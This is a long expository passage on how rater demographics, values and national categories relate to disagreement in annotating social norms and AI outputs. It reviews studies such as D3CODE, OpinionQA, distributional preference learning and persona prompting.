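What people write about their lives may be a better clue to their moral disagreements. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others judge whether the poster was in the wrong. A model predicted each commenter's verdict from other comments they had written on the forum.

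The model predicted verdicts with 71.4% accuracy when given five comments on similar situations, compared with 67.1% when given five random comments. The first figure is barely better than always answering "not in the wrong", which would be right about 70% of the time. But on a score that gives both verdicts equal weight, the model reached 62.6, while the constant answer would get about 41. Henderson and colleagues also sorted the comments into demographics, experiences, attitudes and relationships, but choosing comments from the whole unsorted pool worked best. That pool was also much bigger, which makes it easier to find a comment about a similar quarrel.

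### Politics as a rater category

Politics is the clearest case of a category that predicts answers well, at least in the United States and on political questions, as both OpinionQA and the 2012 vote show. People choose a party or call themselves conservative partly because of the opinions such surveys ask about, so this result is expected. A political label is therefore closer to a very short value profile than to an ordinary demographic category such as age.

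The advantage of grouping people by politics shrinks when they judge other kinds of text. Kumar and colleagues recorded both politics and the importance of religion, and religiosity was the best single grouping for that dataset in Sorensen and colleagues' tests. Few datasets of abusive language record their raters' politics, so this is hard to check elsewhere.

Politics may also affect raters differently depending on their other traits. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) divides US raters by age, ethnicity and politics and examines how often they declared a tie between two models. The analysis predicts each subgroup's tie rate by adding separate adjustments for two traits. This left only 7% of the variation between subgroups unexplained for age and politics, so those traits acted almost independently, but 41% for politics and ethnicity.

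The differences behind the second figure are small, with no subgroup's tie rate more than two percentage points from the prediction. Ties are also weak evidence about values, since a rater may find both answers equally good, bad or dull.

### Disagreement inside a community

Some teams respond to these problems by having the people a text is about rate it. For example, gay raters seem the right people to judge a post that contains a slur against gay people. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such raters agree with each other about reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves to show solidarity or pride.

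Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters judged posts containing a slur against their own community, with 100 posts selected for each of three slurs. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 for the slur against gay people, 0.06 for the one against Black people and 0.21 for the one against women.

Only 21 people completed the study's task, so each figure is based on six to nine raters. The researchers recruited them through groups for Black, queer and women AI researchers. This should have made them more alike in education and profession than their communities at large, but they still disagreed almost as much as if they had chosen at random.

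Not all of this disagreement was about values. The posts often didn't show who had written them, so each rater had to imagine an author. Yet even when raters assumed the author belonged to the community, their agreement on whether to report the posts was only 0.18, compared with 0.15 when they assumed an outside author. In interviews with seven of the raters, family and personal history seemed to explain some of the remaining differences.

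Every rater belonged to the targeted community, so the study can't show whether insiders agree with each other more than with outsiders. Its result is still a problem for any team that recruits two or three members of a community and treats their majority vote as the community's opinion.

### Can the categories be dropped?

Because demographics predict so little, developers can stop collecting them for some purposes. A team that wants to predict what a particular rater will say, and has 20 of that person's ratings, gains almost nothing from knowing the person's race. Adding demographics can even make predictions worse, as Cai and Zafarani found for comments on which everyone agreed. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse, since people can choose their values to some extent but not where they were born.

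But predictive information is averaged over all items and raters, so it can hide disagreements that a developer needs to know about. Suppose two groups agree on 95 of 100 replies and split 70/30 in opposite directions on the other five. The group label provides 0.12 bits on each of those five replies, but only 0.006 bits on average across all 100. Random variation between training runs could easily obscure an effect that small, even though the groups would disagree on one reply in twenty. In DIVE, too, race explained very little of the overall variance but would have changed some safety verdicts.

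The average understates a group's disagreement even more when the group is small. Suppose everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the pool objects to a reply, while the other 99% of raters are evenly split. Knowing who belongs to the group removes all doubt about its members' answers, but lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits.

A category may also predict poorly because its boundaries are badly chosen. In DICES, a single label for Asian women would have been a poor predictor, because East Asian and South Asian women leaned in opposite directions. The five-dataset test by Orlikowski and colleagues used only the four traits that all the datasets had recorded, after converting them to a common set of labels. It did not test religion or politics, and its poor result for demographics applies only to the labels it used.

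Researchers could use this defence to excuse any failure, because there is always a finer category that nobody has tried. To support it, they have to name the better category in advance and show that it predicts the ratings of new people, as political affiliation does on OpinionQA.

Besides predicting ratings, developers use categories to check whether a system treats some people worse than others. Sorensen and colleagues say that demographics remain important for this even where value profiles predict better. Gupta and colleagues argue that one group's view may deserve priority when its members know more about a harm or have more to lose from it. Prediction tests cannot settle whether they are right, but acting on their proposal would require knowing which raters belong to the group.

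An analyst who sorted the raters by strictness would have found that strict raters objected to the chatbot's cheerful reply about the lynching tree more often than lenient ones, as they do for nearly every reply. Finding the gap between Black and White raters required asking about race.

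## Value surveys across countries: nation, religion, class and caste

Social scientists have surveyed people's values in dozens of countries for decades, and they often record religion, income and occupation along with age and gender. Because they record many categories for the same people, researchers can compare which ones are associated with differences in values. Few rater pools allow this comparison, because their designers record only a few traits and usually have to infer values from ratings.

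### How much of people's values goes with their country

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three sets of survey answers to find out how far people in the same country share values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries rated how important different values were to them. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, 42,359 people in 19 European countries read short descriptions of imaginary people and marked how similar each one was to themselves. The World Values Survey supplied answers from another 84,887 people in 62 countries. A pattern that appears in all three is unlikely to come from the wording of one questionnaire.

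Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) report in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* that country explains 2% to 12% of individual variation on average. Smith and Bond (2019) give a range of 6% to 26% for single types of value in *Cultures and Persons*, so some types seem to depend on country much more than others. If there were only two countries, of equal size, country would explain about 12% of the variation in whether people hold a value if 67% held it in one country and 33% in the other. It would explain about 2% if the split were 57% and 43%.

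Conformity was the only type of value that people seemed to share with their compatriots. In Schwartz's scheme it includes obedience and honouring one's parents, so a rater's country might be informative about how they would judge a reply about moving a mother into a care home.

### Occupation, wealth and class

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) compared country with other ways of grouping people by pooling 558 studies that used four value scales from the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The scales include individualism and power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power as normal. Country accounted for between 16% and 21% of the variance. Occupation, with only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variance in power distance and for more than country did in individualism. Country accounted for more of the variance in "masculinity", which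 measures how far people prize competition over care and quality of life (18.5%, against 12.8% for occupation).

Age and gender explained almost nothing, although hate speech researchers report them far more often than their raters' profession or income.

All these percentages are probably too high for individuals. Each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers, which removed the differences between people in the same sample. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's data in which country explained only 1% to 7% of the variance in answers. Occupation's 50% would probably shrink too if researchers could calculate it from individual answers.

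In *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, Greenfield (2013) offers an explanation for the low figures. She argues that values adapt to living conditions such as wealth, schooling and city life. Since every country has rich and poor people, in cities and in the countryside, each will contain a range of values, and people in the same social position in different countries should hold similar ones. Taras and colleagues give the example of a Manhattan lawyer whose work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

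Greenfield also thinks countries have become more divided internally since 1980, when Hofstede established the nation as the usual unit for comparing values. That may be true, but the low figures aren't evidence for it, because Hofstede's own figure was already low. According to Taras and colleagues, he reported in 1980 that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in his survey.

### Country against fifteen other traits

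A recent European study tested country and social position together, though for a different outcome. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, took 47 questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel had answered in 2023 and 2024. They put the questions to ten language models or model settings, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. Each person then got a score for how closely their answers matched the model's:

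match on one question = 1 − (distance between the two answers / number of possible answers)

The researchers averaged this over the questions that every model had answered. They then tried to predict each person's score from country, from 15 other traits such as religion, education, income and occupation, and from all of these together. They always tested the predictions on people whose data had not been used to fit the prediction model.

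Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variance, depending on the language model. That was at least as much as all 15 other traits combined. Country and the other traits together explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so country and social position each explained some variance that the other did not.

The researchers also checked whether countries differed only because some have more graduates or more religious people. They gave more weight to underrepresented groups in each country so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The gaps between countries hardly changed, which is evidence against the view that people in the same social position think alike everywhere.

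However, the result depended on what the researchers counted as a value. When they kept only the 21 questions from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which are about abstract priorities, country explained much less than the other traits for six of the ten models, though it still explained much more for Claude Opus 4.6. The full list also covers gay adoption, climate change and European unification, on which national politics and media may influence people more.

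Among the individual traits, religion produced the widest gap. Protestants' average match with the models was 0.051 higher than Muslims', while women's was only about 0.01 higher than men's. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09. (With 30 countries and two genders, the most extreme countries would be further apart than the genders even if both traits mattered equally.)

These scores measure how well a model matches people, not how much people differ from each other. If the model picks the middle of a five-point scale, someone who strongly agrees and someone who strongly disagrees both score 1 − 2/5, or 0.6, so comparing scores by demographic category would not reveal their disagreement. Two of the models tended to choose the midpoint. The researchers also questioned the models only in English.

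Combinations of traits added little in this study, in contrast to the findings on East Asian women in DICES and young Black raters in DIVE. Averaging over dozens of questions may have hidden groups that are distinctive on only a few. The ethnicity question also recorded only whether people felt they belonged to their country's ethnic majority, so a Roma man in Bulgaria and a woman of Turkish descent in Germany could share one category.

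### Religion and income in the World Values Survey

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ranked demographic traits such as country, religion and income by how well they predict answers to the World Values Survey. They used a random forest, which builds many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits respondents by these traits to group people with similar answers. A trait ranks high if splitting on it makes the answers within each group much more uniform. Religion, income or occupation ranked well above country for some values.

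As with DiADEM's weights, a high rank doesn't mean a trait predicts much. The method also tends to favour traits with many possible values, and it splits importance between traits that overlap. Most Egyptians are Muslims who speak Arabic, so a tree can often identify them by religion or language without using country. Country may then look unimportant even though the trees are getting much the same information from religion and language.

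Zhu and colleagues then built training data from people's answers, describing each person by 11 traits. If people with identical profiles answered a question differently, the researchers discarded those answers, which removed about 9% of the samples and the disagreement within those profiles. About two thirds of the samples came from profiles that matched nobody else's, so the filter kept them automatically, and one person's answer could stand for everyone with the same 11 traits.

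Even after this filtering, the trained model predicted only 48.6% of answers correctly for combinations of traits it had not seen. This is better than guessing, since the questions had several possible answers, but 11 traits are clearly not enough to predict many of the answers.

### Raters in 21 countries

None of these surveys asked people to judge AI outputs or offensive text. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the dataset behind the regional comparison in the group association study, comes closer because it has both ratings and moral values from the same people. In it, 4,309 people in 21 countries each rated about 40 social media comments from not offensive at all to extremely offensive, then filled out a questionnaire on six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity.

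*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the same raters and found significant differences in average score between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Raters in the "Arab Culture" region gave the highest average score, 1.19, and those in Oceania and the "Sinosphere", which includes China, gave the lowest, 0.80. Scores varied so widely within each region that even this gap accounts for only about 2% of the variance in scores across the highest and lowest regions.

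Across the whole dataset, differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance, country 2.9% and region 0.7%. The rest came from the comments and from unexplained variation. Country and region together made up 3.6 of the 43.1 points attributable to raters, or about 8%. This is within the 2% to 12% range that Hanel and colleagues give for values themselves. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* reports the same pattern in ratings of other people's traits, where differences between raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance on average and country for 1.4%.

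The 39.5% reflects both people's values and how strictly they use the scale. The moral questionnaire helps separate the two. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the difference was 0.05. Both effects are statistically significant but modest. Two people from the same country who are two points apart on care would differ by about 0.28 points in their ratings on average, less than the 0.39-point gap between the most and least offended regions.

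Davani and colleagues conclude that personal values matter more than a country's average values, but their figures don't firmly support this. The estimated effect of a country's average care score (0.27) was larger than that of a person's own score, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With only 21 countries, the study could easily miss a real effect of that size.

Some regional differences may come from misreading, since every comment was in English. Raters could mark comments they didn't understand, and the researchers left those answers out of the later analysis. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe marked about 6% of comments this way, compared with about 2% for raters in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Native speakers seem unlikely to have understood less. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case some scores from other regions are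 guesses.

### What D3CODE's labels merge

"Sub-Saharan Africa" in D3CODE consists of Ghana and Nigeria, and "Oceania" of Australia and New Zealand. China's average was below 0.6, which lowered the Sinosphere's average. More than two thirds of China's raters were aged 30 to 50, a much larger proportion than elsewhere, so it is hard to tell whether the low scores reflect China or just this pool. The researchers repeated the regional analysis without China and still found differences between regions.

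The "Arab Culture" label is the most doubtful. Davani and colleagues recruited people by where they lived, including in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where close to nine in ten residents are foreigners, many of them from South Asia. An Indian engineer in Dubai who reads English well could easily have joined the study and been counted in the Arab average.

The study set quotas for gender and age within each region, but none for ethnicity, religion or caste. Its English requirement probably excluded many poorer and less educated people in countries such as Brazil and Egypt. If values differ by class as much as Taras and colleagues suggest, the study will understate the variation within those countries.

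### Official categories stop at the border

A team could try to fix this by adding an ethnicity question to every country's form, but no single list would work. Governments count different things, because they built their categories around different histories. The disagreements in this table are examples of what a US-style list of races would be likely to miss, and none of the studies above measured them:

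| Country | What officials record | A disagreement that a US-style list would miss |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 19 ethnic groups under five headings | Irish Travellers and other white raters on a joke about Travellers |
| Brazil | Colour or race: white, black, brown, yellow, Indigenous | Black and brown raters on who should get a university place reserved for both |
| France | Birthplace and nationality, but not race | Devout and secular raters of Algerian descent on banning headscarves in schools |
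| India | Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, with all castes planned for 2027 | Dalit and Brahmin raters on whether caste quotas are fair |

The census in England and Wales has included an ethnic group question since 1991. In 2021 the "White" heading had separate boxes for "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" and "Roma", which are not among the main US categories. About 71,000 people chose the first box, so a pool of 1,000 raters matched to the census would probably include one. Prolific's five groups, which follow British practice, would also put that person under "White". Shared labels can also mislead, because "Asian" in everyday British use usually means someone of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent, while many Americans think first of East Asians.

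Brazilian officials ask about colour, not ancestry, so full siblings can belong to different groups. A 1976 survey that let people describe their own colour received more than 130 different answers. In the 2022 census, 45.3% chose *parda*, or brown, 43.5% white and 10.2% black. Official statistics and activists often combine black and brown people as *negros*, which makes them a majority but hides any disagreement between them. On an American form, a brown Brazilian might mark Black, White, several races or "Some other race", and US officials don't normally count Brazilians as Hispanic.

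French law restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, though it allows exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that researchers studying diversity could use objective facts such as birthplace, but could not base their work on ethnic origin or race. The French state regards citizens as equal individuals whom it should not sort by origin, which is close to the "colorblind" argument for dropping race from the US census. Critics reply, as Du Bois might have, that discrimination continues whether or not anyone counts its victims. But a race question like the one on the US census wouldn't reveal the headscarf disagreement, because people on both sides could mark the same box.

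The 1931 census was the last in India to publish figures for castes generally. Since independence, census officials have counted only the Scheduled Tribes and the Scheduled Castes, communities once treated as untouchable, many of whose members call themselves Dalits. In 2011 the Scheduled Castes made up 16.6% of the population and the Scheduled Tribes 8.6%, so about three quarters of Indians had no caste category in the results. A separate government survey that year asked everyone about caste, but people gave millions of different names for their castes, clans and surnames, and the government never published the full caste figures.

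In April 2025 the Indian government agreed to count all castes in the next census. It scheduled the listing of houses for April to September 2026 and the main population count, including caste, for February 2027. India is preparing to expand its official categories while the US Census Bureau proposes to drop race and ethnicity. Researchers could use the new figures to set caste quotas for rater pools for the first time, but only after an enormous number of caste names have been merged into groups large enough to compare.

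The lists also differ on religion. Census officials in India, Brazil, and England and Wales ask about it, while those in France and the United States don't. A developer who builds rater forms from official categories would therefore record raters' religion in some countries but not others, although religion was one of the traits that most clearly separated people by their values in Europe.

### Is country a fair stand-in for culture?

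People in one country usually live under the same laws, and they often share schools, news media and a language. Taras and colleagues accept these as good reasons to expect shared values, though they conclude that country is a poor proxy for culture. National laws can also affect ratings directly. A Dutch rater may accept a chatbot's explanation of how to ask a doctor for assisted dying, while a Polish rater calls it unsafe because assisted dying is illegal in Poland. They may have the same values, but a developer still needs to know where such a reply would be acceptable.

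National averages are also useful for questions about nations. Smith and Bond cite an analysis that found 87 significant links between countries' individualism scores and other national measures. They warn against using such scores to predict what an individual will do, which would be the ecological fallacy again.

Taras and colleagues argue against treating country as a proxy for culture, noting that many borders never matched cultural groups. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. A single "Nigeria" label covers hundreds of ethnic groups and two large religions, and D3CODE's regional label is broader still. Migration and international media further weaken the match between country and culture.

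Part of this dispute may come from comparing different things. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value would matter. The examples showed several clear national differences but also varied widely within each country. In a second study, 677 people could generally match an example to its value, even if only people in another country had thought of it. Hanel and colleagues also cite research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less.

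Raters judge concrete replies, while values surveys ask about abstract words such as "equality". If people in two countries care equally about family but disagree about whether moving a relative into a care home betrays it, a values questionnaire will show little difference between them, but their ratings of a chatbot's reply about care homes may be far apart. This could also be why country mattered more in the European study when the questions included gay adoption and climate change. The low percentages from surveys of abstract values may understate how much country matters for particular replies, although country still explained very little in D3CODE, where people judged concrete texts.

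## Model experiments: how categories enter training and evaluation

Developers can use a dataset's demographic categories to score a model against each group's opinions, train it to satisfy the groups labeled in the data, or prompt it to answer as a member of a group.

### Scoring a model against group opinions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA test from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, with 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to family life. They give a model a question, read off the probability it assigns to each answer, and compare those probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far. If four answers run from "A great deal" to "Not at all", moving 10% of the probability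 by one step costs 0.1, and moving it by three steps costs 0.3. A model's score for a group is then:

representativeness = average over questions of [1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)]

A score of 1 means that the model's answers are spread exactly like the group's, so disagreement within the group affects the score. Suppose half of a group picks the first of the four answers and half picks the last. If a model puts all its probability on the first answer, matching the group would require moving half of that probability three steps, which gives a distance of 1.5 and a score of 0.5. A model that puts all its probability on the second answer also scores 0.5.

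The 60 groups come from Pew's form, and each is defined by a single trait, such as age, religion, income or party. One question asks about "race or origin" and offers White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Other, with no box for Middle Eastern and North African people. A model could match Lebanese Americans' views very badly and no score would show it. Young Black women and other intersectional groups also have no score, although researchers could calculate some from Pew's data on individuals.

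Santurkar and colleagues scored nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long obsolete. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the US population as a whole than any of the models was. The usual summary of the paper is that human feedback made OpenAI's models more liberal. The scores are a little stranger than that. In this table, davinci had learned only from internet text, while text-davinci-003 had also had training on human feedback:

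| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model matched every one of these groups worse, though the decline was smaller for liberals and people with high incomes. The match worsened mainly because the model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and hardly any group is that united. For instance, its answers on approval of Joe Biden were more uniform than those of Democrats.

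It isn't clear that the rater pool caused these scores. The groups that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best resemble the contractors OpenAI had described, and people aged 65 and over, who were almost absent from that pool, were among the worst matched. But Santurkar and colleagues point out that the data and workers behind the commercial models aren't public. Older people also had low scores with the models that had learned only from internet text, without rater feedback.

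### GPT-4 as one more rater

When a language model replaces human raters, developers need to know whose ratings it reproduces. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 score the 350 conversations in the smaller DICES set, each of which every rater had judged. Its scores correlated at 0.61 with the share of raters who called each conversation unsafe. After the researchers reduced the scores to safe or unsafe, GPT-4 still tracked the raters' average more closely than about four in five individual raters did.

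Movva and colleagues then calculated the correlation separately for ten groups, formed by crossing race and gender. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the demographic labels 5,000 times. None of the ten correlations fell outside the ranges from the shuffled labels. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 agrees with all groups equally, because the ranges were wide enough to hide differences that would matter. They conclude that the dataset is too small to settle the question.

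The differences between individuals were easier to see. The standard deviation of raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across all raters, and within groups it ranged from 0.075 for Latina women to 0.132 for Asian men. Knowing a rater's race and gender therefore often did not help narrow down how closely that person agreed with GPT-4.

Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe, comparing White raters with Black, Asian and Latino raters in turn. Its answers had almost no correlation with the measured gaps, but those gaps are noisy. With about 25 raters in each group, the difference between two groups on one conversation has a standard error of around 14 percentage points. If the real gaps typically vary by 7 points from one conversation to the next, even perfect predictions would correlate with the measured gaps at only about 0.46. GPT-4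 fell far below that, so it clearly could not predict the gaps well. A weak ability to predict them, correlating at 0.2 with the real gaps, would have produced a measured correlation of about 0.09, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

The study's most interpretable disagreement was unrelated to the demographic categories. GPT-4 rated as safe 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of them, a user had asked for advice on something like health, money or a relationship and received a harmless-sounding reply. Many raters seem to have thought that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice. A developer who replaced these raters with GPT-4 would miss that objection, whichever groups the raters belonged to.

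### What a reward model does with differences nobody recorded

In ordinary training, the reward model's input does not include who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. Examples include a rater's income and her experience of nursing her father.

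They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

The ten raters who judged the care-home reply can illustrate how this differs from majority rule. We can call that reply A and the one that urges the daughter to look first for ways to keep her mother at home B, and add a third, C, in which the chatbot declines to discuss the matter. Six raters rank them A, B, C. The other four rank them B, C, A, because they would rather the chatbot declined to discuss it than told her to put her career first.

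| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Reply B wins, although six of the ten raters prefer A. If the developers had left out C, A would have won, so the minority did well only because of which replies were compared. The rule also lets raters gain by misreporting their preferences. If the six claimed to prefer C to B, the count for B would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

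Minorities do worse when their preferences are strong and the majority's are weak. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, whose users say whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. If 80% of users come from high-income families, most feedback will be against including this information. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student, while boredom takes away 1 point for a high-income student. Including it gives the average user 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points, but the reward model still learns to score replies higher without it. More data wouldn't help. They also prove that comparisons alone can't always show which answer has the higher average benefit, however many are collected. The problem is milder when hidden differences affect all answers in the same way, because the reward model then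 normally ranks answers by average benefit.

### Protecting the worst-off labelled group

If the data do record groups, developers can train for the group that the model serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this with a technique that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the raters' comparisons. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all comparisons. Theirs minimises the largest loss of any group:

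minimise, over models: the maximum, over groups, of the average loss on that group's comparisons

Each group has a weight. When the model does badly on a comparison from one group, the program raises that group's weight, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the model in proportion to them. If the model keeps doing badly on a group's comparisons, that group's influence on training grows. On global opinion data divided by group, the method significantly improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the gaps between groups, compared with training that ignored the worst case.

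But the protection covers only groups with a label. Imagine a pool in which 70% of raters are under 40, and 10% of each age band have cared for an ageing relative at home. The form asks about age and not about caring. The developer is choosing between three replies, with these shares of raters finding each one acceptable:

| Reply | Under 40 | 40 and over | All raters | Carers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
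| First | 90% | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Third | 66% | 66% | 66% | 80% |

Training for the average picks the first reply. Training for the worst-off age band picks the second, because its lowest figure in the two age columns is 70%. The carers, for whom the program has no label, drop from 50% to 10%. If carers were labelled, the same method would choose the third reply, whose lowest figure for any group is 66%. So a method designed to protect minorities can leave an unrecorded one worse off than averaging would, though with other numbers the carers might gain by luck.

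Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's label to the prompt, so a model could give younger people the first reply and older people the second. Older carers would still get the second reply, which only 10% of carers accept.

Disagreement inside a labelled group causes a different problem. If a group splits evenly on every comparison, no model can get its loss below 1 bit, the loss from guessing at random. A second group that agrees 90% of the time could have a loss as low as 0.47 bits. But because only the worst group's loss counts, a model that learns the second group's preferences scores no better overall than one that guesses at random for both groups. The program will keep raising the weight of the evenly split group even though no model can get its loss below 1 bit, whether its members hold different convictions or rated carelessly. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that aiming only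 at the worst case can be too conservative and can lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between worst-case and average performance.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) pursues a similar goal with separate reward functions for different parts of the population. In a small test, the trained model wrote text that was both positive and short, satisfying a majority preference and a minority one. This was an easy case because the two preferences were compatible, whereas no reply can both tell the daughter to put her career first and tell her not to.

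### Detecting disagreement without labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that needs no demographic labels for raters. It estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range widens when raters' choices conflict in ways that the text doesn't explain, so a developer can tell that something unrecorded is dividing the raters.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's early feedback data, where some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They mixed the two sets and hid which instruction each rater had followed. One version of the model, when trained on the helpfulness choices alone, attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the text itself. That share was 77% for the harmlessness choices alone and 53% for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture revealed the conflict between the two instructions, even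 though the model had no information about them.

The wider ranges also helped reduce how often harmful answers were preferred. The researchers took prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. For a model that scored every answer by the bottom end of its range, the figure was 13%, and that model was only about two percentage points less accurate at recognising helpful replies.

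However, the hidden difference in that test was between two sets of instructions, not between people with different values. The method can flag the care-home reply as divisive, but the developer can't learn from it that carers are the ones objecting, or whether the division comes from a moral objection or from two readings of an unclear question. Judging answers by their worst plausible score also favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, and on a contested subject that may mean a refusal to answer.

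### Asking a model to answer as a group member

A team with too few raters from some group could prompt a model to answer as members of that group would. Santurkar and colleagues tested this approach with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They told the model about the group in three ways, including an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat, and kept whichever worked best on each question. Although this selection favored the models, most improved only modestly, and usually by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched some groups less well than others.

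Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested the practice more directly in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). They compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to misportray groups, giving answers closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members actually say. The models also flattened groups, giving answers that varied much less than those of real members.

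Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that both faults result from how the models learn. Internet text rarely comes with its author's identity, so a model can't easily separate what a group's members write from what other people write about them. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. Changing the prompts and settings reduced the faults but didn't eliminate them. Flattening is probably the worse fault for studying value disagreement, because it removes the disagreement within groups, which accounts for most of the variation in real ratings.

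Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to put the variety back. For each survey question and country, their method:

1. starts with age and gender and has a language model pick other relevant traits from education, religion and ethnicity;
2. combines the traits into groups, using public population figures, and drops combinations that the language model considers implausible;
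3. writes a fictional person for each group, and then several different perspectives that people in that group might hold;
4. predicts a spread of answers from each perspective and averages them, first within groups and then across them.

The method uses no real survey answers. Wu and colleagues checked its predictions against surveys from 131 countries. They measured the difference with a distance that is 0 when two sets of answer shares are identical. The predictions were 8% to 26% closer to the real shares than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that trains a separate model for each broad community and takes one distribution of answers from each.

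They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the full set of questions, reducing each group to a single perspective worsened the results more than removing the demographic groups while keeping the variety of perspectives. With one model, using a single perspective raised the distance from 0.211 to 0.314 for countries, and from 0.267 to 0.381 for the smaller groups within them. The comparison covers 79% of the smaller groups, and the real figures for them are rough because a national survey often has very few people who share the same age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. On questions about health and the environment, choosing the right traits for each question mattered most.

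That supports the idea that people within a demographic group differ a great deal, but it doesn't mean that the invented perspectives resemble theirs. Language models tend to be overconfident about a single answer, and averaging almost any set of varied guesses will correct some of that. When Wu and colleagues had a larger model write the perspectives, the new ones differed a lot from the old, yet the distance on the full set barely changed, going from 0.268 to 0.279. They take this as a sign that the structure of the method matters more than the wording. It could equally mean that, on broad questions, what the perspectives contain doesn't matter much. (On health and the environment the larger model's perspectives did noticeably worse, so there the content did matter.)

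The group sizes are also rough. The method multiplies the traits' shares as if the traits were unrelated. If 6% of a country follows a minority religion and 20% of the country is over 65, it assumes that 1.2% of people are both. If the minority is mostly recent immigrants, of whom only 5% are over 65, the true figure is 0.3%. Weighting every group equally gave slightly better predictions than giving larger groups more weight, because the method made bigger errors on the larger groups. Wu and colleagues warn that the invented people may be stereotypes, and that the plausibility check may throw out small groups that exist.

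### Describing values instead of naming groups

Another way to avoid stereotypes might be to tell the model what people value and leave out who they are. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, did this for 22 of the groups in OpinionQA. They used 5% of the survey data to estimate how strongly each group supports values such as security or tradition, and wrote the result into the prompt. The model then had to predict the group's most common answer to other questions. These are the percentages it got right with only the group's name and then with the value profile:

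| Groups defined by | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 58.1 → 61.6 | 42.8 → 52.5 | 48.9 → 60.4 |
| Religion | 57.1 → 59.3 | 44.5 → 57.4 | 57.7 → 58.8 |
| Sex | 58.1 → 61.2 | 52.6 → 54.3 | 51.7 → 58.9 |
| Political party | 51.9 → 53.2 | 52.6 → 55.4 | 59.8 → 58.9 |
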